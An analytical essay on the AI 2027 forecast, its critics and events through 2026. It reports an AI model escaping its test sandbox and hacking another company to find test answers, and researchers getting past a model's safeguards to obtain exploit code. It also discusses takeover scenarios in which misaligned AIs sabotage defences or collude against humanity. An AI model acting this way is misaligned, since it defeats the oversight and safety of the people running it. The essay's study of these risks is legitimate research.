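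A decisive meeting is realistic if very few people know what the AI can do, as in *AI 2027*. Such a scene also gives officials who read the story something specific to do differently, which is much easier to follow than advice to change a company's culture.

The timetable has a larger effect. During 2027, the AIs in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. Chief executives, presidents and AIs can act within days, but most lawsuits, bills and elections take longer than the gap between one AI model and the next. The team called this speed roughly its median guess, and thought the change could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or quickly. At the slowest speed, it would take five years, from 2027 to the end of 2031, with a presidential election and two congressional elections along the way. At the fastest, it would take about ten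 weeks, and even the Oversight Committee might not form in time. Congress would have the same legal powers at either speed, but far more chance to use them at the slower one.

AI 2027 bases its dates on forecasts of computing power and research speed, so its fast pace isn't merely for excitement. If it is right about the speed, a story with time for long hearings would be falsely reassuring. Institutions can sometimes act quickly, though. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, and Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But that law gave power to the President, so a legislature that acts quickly doesn't necessarily gain control.

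The title of *AI 2027* drew attention to the earliest part of the forecast. Kokotajlo wrote in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that one colleague had wanted to call the scenario "AI 2028" and another "AI Endgame", and that he later regretted not listening to the first.

### Two endings, and rivals who only react

A story with two endings favours the two actors who win in them. Readers of *AI 2027* are likely to remember a contest between a misaligned AI and a committee. Neither ending shows several actors each controlling part of the AI, or people losing control for a while and then regaining it. *AI 2027* mentions a less dramatic future only in a side box, where it says that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason mostly in readable English. People would then notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The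 Government Office for Science allows for mixed outcomes by saying that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include parts of each.

Two endings do show clearly what one decision might change. They also save work, because each yes-or-no split doubles the number of endings, and five splits would produce 32. The *AI 2027* team explored many other branches while writing, and it planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives from other people.

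Another habit is to let the main characters plan while everyone else reacts. In AI 2027, the White House draws up plans in August 2027 for taking rival companies' datacentres, attacking Chinese ones and dealing with a rogue AI. Those companies ask for regulation only after falling behind. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, but no union, party or movement in the story spends that year preparing for 2027. This makes the President and OpenBrain look stronger, because hardly anyone outside the project is ready to resist them. China is an exception, since its spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and its leaders debate whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

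*AI 2027* portrays the public as passive, and the best excuse for this is that it is hard to plan for a system whose existence is secret. The team's tabletop exercises help correct this habit because each player pursues the goals of a particular role. But each game has only 8 to 14 players, so most of the world is not represented.

### Do defenders stand still?

Vitalik Buterin made a related criticism in July 2025. He argued that in the race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. Yet the team expects that ending to include cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If technology improves that quickly, he argued, people should have much better defences too.

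Buterin's main example is the biological attack that kills humanity. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of a disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, the total reduction is 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would leave about one new case per patient or fewer, and an outbreak could not grow. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses might also reveal a weapon designed to spread unnoticed. Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose, though he doesn't promise humans a clear victory.

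According to Buterin, such defences would succeed only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- It can't persuade people that they don't need defences.

To meet the third condition, he wants people to have their own loyal AIs that are almost as capable as the AI trying to manipulate them. Cities, smaller countries, second-placed companies and individuals would then have a say that they lack in *AI 2027*.

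Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with an aligned AI could defeat any particular method of attack, but he expects that no such rival would be left. The race ending doesn't mention a merger of American companies, but he imagines that one happens there too, or that the leading company drives its competitors out of business. The misaligned AIs would then develop everyone's defences, and could quietly leave out those that worked. Defences alone wouldn't win a war either. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in America and China.

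Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He thinks this is unlikely because making an AI safe would probably delay a company by more than three months.

The researcher Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thought that defenders could safely be six months behind, because an AI takeover would take years, as would building the factories and robots for it. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the American projects into one. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, worried that several misaligned AIs would cooperate against humanity. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to humans, since people could use legal institutions to make their offers credible. Finnveden thought such deals were worth trying but doubted that people would offer AIs a large enough share of future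 resources.

The disagreement is mostly about whether power becomes concentrated before defences spread. A scenario with one leading company assumes that power concentrates first. Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be much messier than the story, which the team kept simple partly to keep the word count low. So the ease of the AI's victory in the story is not good evidence of how easy the team expects a takeover to be.

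### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the timetable. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to change society gradually, as organisations learn to use it.

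Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in a more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They don't want to protect every such delay, and ask how regulators could make trials faster.

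Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI company heads for assuming that superintelligence will remove all these obstacles, and add that some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same. Much of *AI 2027* fits that description, since the actor with the best AI can soon control nearly everything else. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, regulators, courts, professions and customers would have time to decide what AI may do, and no company could gain control simply by building the most capable model.

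The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overcome these limits. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously but want to measure progress towards it by testing AI on open-ended work, where success is hard to check automatically. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models.

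Even people close to *AI 2027* disagree about how quickly AI will spread. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will spread to most jobs within three years of becoming useful for them, and a 50% chance that it will do so within ten. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years, but that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

Slow adoption might not protect anyone, however, if a few people can gain control before AI reaches most workplaces. In AI 2027, procurement rules delay the Department of Defense's use of OpenBrain's AI in 2026, but this doesn't slow the company's research. Institutions matter more later, when the AI needs weapons, factories and the cooperation of officials. A cautious army could stop the takeover in the race ending by keeping humans in charge of its weapons. The pace of adoption therefore matters most in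 institutions that could defend people against a takeover.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen looked for points of agreement with Kapoor and Narayanan. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and wrote the first draft. The text grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

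Kapoor and Narayanan agree with *AI 2027* that AI will remain a broadly normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that life would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such AI within a decade. *AI 2027* considered it more likely than not that companies would do so. Kapoor and Narayanan think that a company couldn't create strong AGI in the laboratory alone, because the AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit its progress. If they are right, a secret project like OpenBrain's would be much less likely to succeed, and people outside it would have more chances to intervene.

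Both sides agree that current AIs should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They also planned to develop measurements that could show early which kind of future is approaching. According to Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team thinks it might eventually make sense to give AIs important responsibilities, after rigorous proof that they are aligned or under adequate control.

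### What if nobody seizes control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence without a coup, a secret plan or a sudden takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces humans in these roles, that need disappears and people's direct control weakens.

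The effects can reinforce each other. Suppose companies replace most of their workers with AI, and the government comes to rely on taxes from those companies instead of taxes on wages. The government then has less reason to listen to citizens and more reason to please the companies. The companies use their money to influence politics and the media, and voters gradually accept policies that reduce their own power further. This could happen even if each company and official responds sensibly to competition and each AI does exactly what its owner wants, so aligning individual AIs would not be enough to prevent it.

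A future in which humans gradually hand decisions to AIs has no obvious turning point. If humans made all important decisions today and handed over 5% of their remaining ones each year, they would make about 36% (0.95²⁰) of them after 20 years. Their share would fall below half in the fourteenth year, but that year's change would be no more dramatic than any other's. A writer who needs a climax has to add a vote, a leak or a scheming AI, and readers may then think that humans can lose power only if someone seizes it.

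It is also hard to say who wins. AI systems might eventually hold all effective control, which would amount to an AI takeover even if no AI had tried to bring it about. Or competition between companies and states might drive events in a direction that no human or AI chose, an outcome that doesn't fit well in a list of possible rulers.

Writers can partly overcome this problem, as CFG did in the ending *The cognitive revolution*. They could also describe one town or tax office every five years. The story would be less exciting, but readers could see how each reasonable decision left people with fewer choices later.

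Another, more basic reply is that slow change may not have time to matter. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, a government, company or AI might seize control long before human influence has faded. Anyone who accepts the *AI 2027* timetable therefore has a good reason to write about a takeover, but if progress takes decades, a takeover story leaves out the gradual loss of influence, which would be one of the most plausible ways for humans to lose control.

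### Why write scenarios at all?

The best argument for writing scenarios is that the writer has to say what happens next. In scenario scrutiny, the writer also asks at each step whether anyone would do better by acting differently. If someone would, the writer has to explain why they don't or change the story.

The AI Futures Project gives several examples of policies that sound better in the abstract than in a concrete scenario. Many people want America to "beat China" to advanced AI, but the essayist Gwern asks what America would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Others want to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Liability may prevent some reckless product releases, but it does little once OpenBrain, the leading company in AI 2027, must choose between trusting its AI system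 Agent-4 and losing its lead. A supporter of liability can reply that it addresses a different danger, in which case the scenario has at least helped clarify which danger that is.

The method changed the team's own plan. In an early version of *AI 2040*, the United States and China agreed to pause development, but the writers realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They added an emergency programme to develop it, which also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

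Writing a scenario can expose gaps in claims about control that abstract arguments can leave unnoticed for years. A writer describing how "the government will take over" has to decide who gives the order, which employees carry it out, and whether the chief executive can change the AI before officials arrive. The claim that "a democratic international project will control AI" raises similar questions about who votes and who can enforce the result.

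The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract, which the client needs to see but which doesn't prove the builder deserves the job. It admits that readers can't tell which steps the writer is sure of, because it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It also warns that readers may argue over details that don't matter, and that writers may become too confident or design policies for only one future. The team therefore wants many scenarios with different starting points, and thinks even a single page is better than nothing.

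Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a short alternative to AI 2027 and predicted that he would struggle to explain who builds the defensive AIs before OpenBrain's AI can interfere. The blogger shanzson responded to the challenge with *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, an alternative inspired by Buterin's essay. Readers can compare two scenarios step by step, which is difficult to do with general arguments that attack or defence has the advantage.

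Specific claims are also easier to check later. *AI 2027* predicted that 40% of China's AI computing power would be in one protected zone by February 2027. That could turn out to be clearly wrong, whereas people could argue for years about a vaguer prediction that China will centralise its AI industry. Claims about effective control are harder to check because outsiders can't see secret loyalties. Even when a prediction fails, it may rule out only one of an actor's routes to power.

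### Changing one assumption at a time

A writer can test how much a habit matters by changing it and rewriting the story. If the writer removes OpenBrain's lead and a committee no longer ends up in control, the lead was important to the committee's success, at least in the writer's view of the world. If the ending stays the same, the lead may matter less than readers thought. The test works only if the other starting assumptions stay fixed. Veld's story changes several at once, so it isn't a clean test.

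Some assumptions can't be changed without changing others. In a closer race, for example, companies may release their models earlier, as they do in Veld's story. The writer should allow such consequences but not add a more competent government for unrelated reasons. Consequences and unrelated changes can be hard to tell apart, since a government might become more competent because it learned about AI earlier.

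Assumptions can also matter in combination. Suppose either independent inspectors or a strong rival company would be enough to stop a chief executive from seizing power. The chief executive then succeeds only if both are missing, so stories that remove just one of them still end safely and can make both seem unimportant. Testing every combination of six yes-or-no assumptions takes 64stories, compared with seven, including the original, for testing them one at a time.

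The writer's taste may also affect the ending. To check this, several people could write from the same premises without seeing each other's drafts. If nearly all of them put the same actor in control, the premises would be a more likely explanation than one writer's taste, though people with similar backgrounds might share blind spots.

Readers can't tell from any of this how likely the premises are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one company has a large lead. A committee has a 40% chance of gaining control if that happens, and a 10% chance if the race is close. Its overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. Readers might infer from a pair of stories that a large lead helps the committee, but they can't get any of the numbers in this calculation from the stories.

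## Have events matched the scenarios' picture of control, and have scenarios shaped events?

Several premises in *AI 2027* have dates that have now passed. As of December 2026, there is a good deal of evidence about its forecasts of AI progress but much less about its forecasts of control, because most of the struggle over who commands the AI takes place in 2027 and 2028 in the scenario. Politicians have also read the scenario, so it may have some effect on the events it describes.

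### How fast has AI progressed?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. A prediction scored 1 if progress was exactly on schedule and 0.5 if progress was half as fast. Overall, progress was estimated at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data pointed to a pace of about 75%.

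The result depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions was already 75% in February, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that topic to dominate, so they averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, which puts it between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

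In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo had earlier moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

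One of their methods is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast as it would be without AI, a gain of 100%, and that this gain doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives Kokotajlo an earlier date.

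### What don't the grades measure?

None of these figures measures who can give orders to an AI. Suppose a reader thinks a committee is twice as likely as a chief executive to end up in control. If progress at 75% of the predicted pace is equally likely either way, learning the pace should not change those odds.

The pace does matter indirectly, because legislatures and courts benefit from more time. At 75% of the predicted speed, a year of events in *AI 2027* would take 16 months. Congress could use the four extra months, but it would still be responding to a crisis rather than following its ordinary legislative process.

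The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Previously, some team members had assumed one thing about this while the project's supplementary materials implied another. This assumption makes the dates easier to interpret, but it leaves out decisions by the people whose power is in question. The US government had shown two months earlier that it was willing to make such decisions.

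### What was the dispute over Fable?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already at odds with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Contract talks broke down, and in March 2026 the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. In April, Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of organisations, warning that its ability to find software flaws made wider distribution too risky.

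On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted partners could use it for cyber defence. Three days later, the government banned foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

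The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, blocking Fable did little to keep this ability from hackers.

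Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, and that the commerce and treasury secretaries helped to calm the dispute. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

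The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the government's order to Anthropic the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, described it as the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point. The effects spread to OpenAI, which limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. It did this at the administration's request, without a public order like Anthropic's.

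For 18 days, the government effectively decided whether customers could use one of the world's most capable models. It didn't decide what goals the model had or how Anthropic trained the next one. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but its American staff could presumably have kept using the model for research. A government that can only block releases may therefore widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public can use.

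The company's head had less influence than in many scenarios. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He took a hands-off role in the later talks, which helped reduce friction, while another co-founder met the commerce secretary. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. This gave officials a kind of leverage that plays little part in *AI 2027*.

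### Did *AI 2027* anticipate the dispute?

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the scenario had predicted "something like the fight over Fable". As evidence, he quoted his blog post of 8 April 2025 on what he had learned from the project. In it, he predicted that AI would frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism, which would put governments under intense pressure to step in. He did not expect full nationalisation, but thought officials would come to treat AI companies rather like uranium miners.

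This was a good forecast of the motive for intervening, but the relationship between the government and the company was quite different from the scenario's. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain wins the President's support in early 2027 and keeps it for most of the year. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the real administration was not being "captured by the leading AI company" and was more willing to be tough with companies than he had expected. He added that this might be partly due to personalities, and that things might have gone differently with OpenAI in the lead. If he is right, a scenario that doesn't specify which real company and president are involved leaves out something important.

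The administration didn't behave as a single actor either. The Defense Department was in open conflict with Anthropic while the Commerce Department negotiated a way out. A scenario in which "the White House" decides would leave out this division, which gave the company someone to bargain with.

### Which claims about control have held up?

The table lists seven claims from *AI 2027*, with the date when each first matters in the story.

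| Claim | Date in the story | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One American company is far ahead | Late 2025 | Contradicted so far |
| The strongest models stay inside the company | January 2027 | Matched in part, early |
| Officials and executives run the leading project together | October 2027 | Not yet testable |
| The government forces companies to merge | November 2027, in the slowdown ending | Not yet testable |
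| China centralises its AI research | Mid-2026 | Contradicted so far |
| Congress stays on the margin | Throughout | Matched so far |
| Staff act as a check on the company | October 2027 | Not yet testable |

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American AI company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, whereas AI 2027 had given its fictional leader, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months. A reader replied that it no longer made sense to speak of a leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. In June, Fable impressed developers so much that they compared other new models to it, but OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready within weeks. Smaller leads than the scenario predicted make it less plausible that anyone could gain power by capturing a single company. A large gap could still open in 2027 if AI begins to speed up research as much as the AI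 Futures Project expects.

The claim about internal models has partly come true ahead of schedule. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April, and did not offer a model of that class to the public until June. But far more outsiders knew about Mythos than know about Agent-2 in the story. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz. So companies that compete with Anthropic or depend on it could see roughly what it had built, and Amazon's researchers were able to raise the alarm about its successor.

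The settlement over Fable includes nothing like the Oversight Committee. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, provide computing power for government tests, and have its staff work alongside the testers. It also supports a shared security standard that would be voluntary at first, though it wants strong regulation later. These measures build on an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI. They give officials more information and warning, but no vote on how Anthropic trains its models. In the story, the committee grows out of a defence contract, whereas in reality the Defense Department was looking for other suppliers.

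The government hasn't merged or nationalised the AI companies, but in *AI 2027* it doesn't do so until November 2027. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecasts a government AI project by 2027 or 2028, so that forecast is also still open. *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* finds that national security agencies are becoming more involved but that no such project exists yet. In June the government held back the company with the most admired model, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it gives the leading company its rivals' chips. That is weak evidence against a merger around the leading company, since a president could still choose a firm he trusts more, as happens in Veld's story.

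In AI 2027, China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research by mid-2026. In August the AI Futures Project counted this as a probable miss because it had seen no sign that the government had combined the country's AI projects or prioritised acquiring chips, though it acknowledged having no particular expertise on China. Its technical forecasts were more accurate. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with about six in the scenario. So China can stay fairly close without a single national project, at least for now.

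Congress had no visible part in the decisions about Fable. The administration imposed the controls, negotiated with the company and lifted the controls on its own authority. In July, Axios described Congress as gridlocked. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* expected legislators to wait for the midterm elections, see how much voters cared about AI, and then feel compelled to act in 2027. The new Congress first meets in January, so this forecast can soon be tested. Action by Congress would contradict *AI 2027* only if it gave Congress some real say over the most powerful models, for example by requiring congressional approval for their release or limiting what a president may order them to do.

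The scenario's whistleblower doesn't go to the *New York Times* until October 2027. In the Fable dispute the warning came from another company, which suggests that outside testers with access to a model can do some of what a whistleblower does. They couldn't do this for a model that its developer never shares outside the company. Kokotajlo still lists legal protection for whistleblowers among the requirements he wants from the government.

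An AI has also escaped its developers' control at least once. In a test at OpenAI, a model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its closed environment, then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a more serious case of misalignment than anything *AI 2027* depicts for 2026. The model was trying to do well on a test and did not take lasting control of anything, so the incident provides little evidence about whether an AI could keep power, but it does make the scenario's early stages look too orderly.

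An early critical response to the scenario, published by MIRI, predicted fiercer competition, worse security, more rogue agents and less "waking up" to the importance of AI. The predictions about competition and rogue agents have held up well. The prediction about security looks plausible, because the AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security that its scenario gave OpenBrain by this point. The prediction of less "waking up" fits China better than it fits the American government, which took AI seriously enough to switch off a model.

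### When does a prediction change its own outcome?

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts by influencing the people who read it. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail and customers cause the failure by withdrawing their money. It can also be self-defeating, as when the newspaper predicts a flood and the town builds a wall and stays dry.

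Forecasts about who will control AI are more likely than most to influence the events they describe, since their readers include people who might take control or prevent someone else from doing so. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that some people mix predictions with recommendations in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that its authors "emphatically are not doing this" because they hope the events will not happen. That is good evidence of their intentions, but readers can still act on the scenario in ways they never wanted.

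### Who has read *AI 2027*?

80,000 Hours puts the number of *AI 2027* readers in the millions. Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented politician among them. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a *New York Times* podcast, published as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance later appeared on the same podcast and told Douthat he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

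Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said part of the difficulty was that China might not pause, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The blogger SE Gyges treats this answer as a failure of the scenario in an exchange published as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Gyges argues that if the authors wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they instead got a reader who saw mainly a race with China. A commenter thought this reading was uncharitable, arguing that American officials had been thinking about competition with China for more than a decade, so it was encouraging that the Vice President would even consider stopping.

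Both readings depend on what Vance thought before he read the scenario, which isn't clear from the interview. He might have given the same answer without reading it. His interest could also have been personal, since the story's vice president wins the 2028 election in the ending where America slows down.

People in China also discussed the scenario. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analysed nine examples from mainstream media, online forums, the video site Bilibili and personal blogs. It suggests that patterns of censorship might offer clues to the government's thinking about advanced AI. Public discussion does not show that China's leaders have read the scenario or believe what it says about them.

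### Do stories about a race encourage racing?

The argument that scenarios shape events is that they change what each government expects of the other, so a story about a race can help cause one. Suppose America's leaders will pause only if they see at least a 70% chance that China will pause too, and they put that chance at 75%. Then they read a vivid story in which both countries race. Their estimate falls to 60%, so they don't pause, and China's leaders see this and don't pause either.

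Gyges adds that *AI 2027* gives American readers a reason to feel good about racing. Only the American AI turns out to be aligned, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same goal. The story might also encourage nationalisation by showing officials which legal powers they could use to merge the companies. Gyges thinks the leading company would welcome this because the government would remove its competitors. The person debating Gyges replied that the scenario's Chinese AI is misaligned for the same reasons as Agent-4, and that what matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, whoever builds it.

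That reply leads to the opposite argument, that such stories prompt safeguards. In the race ending, both governments lose everything to their own AIs. A leader who took this seriously would be less afraid of falling behind and more afraid of winning the race with an AI that nobody controls. In the example, such a leader might accept a pause if the chance of China joining were at least 50%, so the new estimate of 60% would be enough. One story can therefore lower a leader's trust in the other side and still make a pause more likely, depending on which effect is stronger, and nobody has measured either.

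A scenario can also help people prepare, even if it doesn't change what they fear. Someone who has read about secret loyalties knows to ask who can alter an AI's training, and may ask while it is still possible to find out. Alexander defends *AI 2040* on similar grounds, citing Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. The same reasoning applies to less welcome plans, since an official who remembers only the chapter on emergency powers will also have a plan ready.

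### Has the scenario changed any decision?

The evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* is strong. He said he did, and Axios reported it as fact. Showing that it changed a decision would require more evidence, such as an official saying it changed their mind or a policy memo that relies on it, as well as some reason to think the official would otherwise have decided differently.

The Fable controls don't meet this standard. They came more than a year after Vance's interview, and Amazon's report is a much closer cause. Officials who had never heard of *AI 2027* could have reacted to that report in the same way. Alexander and the government may both have been responding to AI's rapid improvement at hacking, with Alexander noticing it earlier. Kokotajlo didn't claim credit when he explained to 80,000 Hours why the administration had been tougher than he expected.

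Influence on other writers is much easier to establish, since CFG has acknowledged using the scenario's projections of computing power. If officials then plan with CFG's scenarios, they may be relying on the original scenario's assumptions without having read it.

A scenario that influences events is also harder to grade. If *AI 2027* frightened governments into an early slowdown, its dates would turn out wrong and critics could call it alarmist, even though its warning had worked. The team now avoids such unfair blame by forecasting its timelines on the assumption that nobody slows AI down. Forecasters could likewise estimate who would end up in charge if no one acted on the forecast, but if someone did act on it, nobody could check the estimate.
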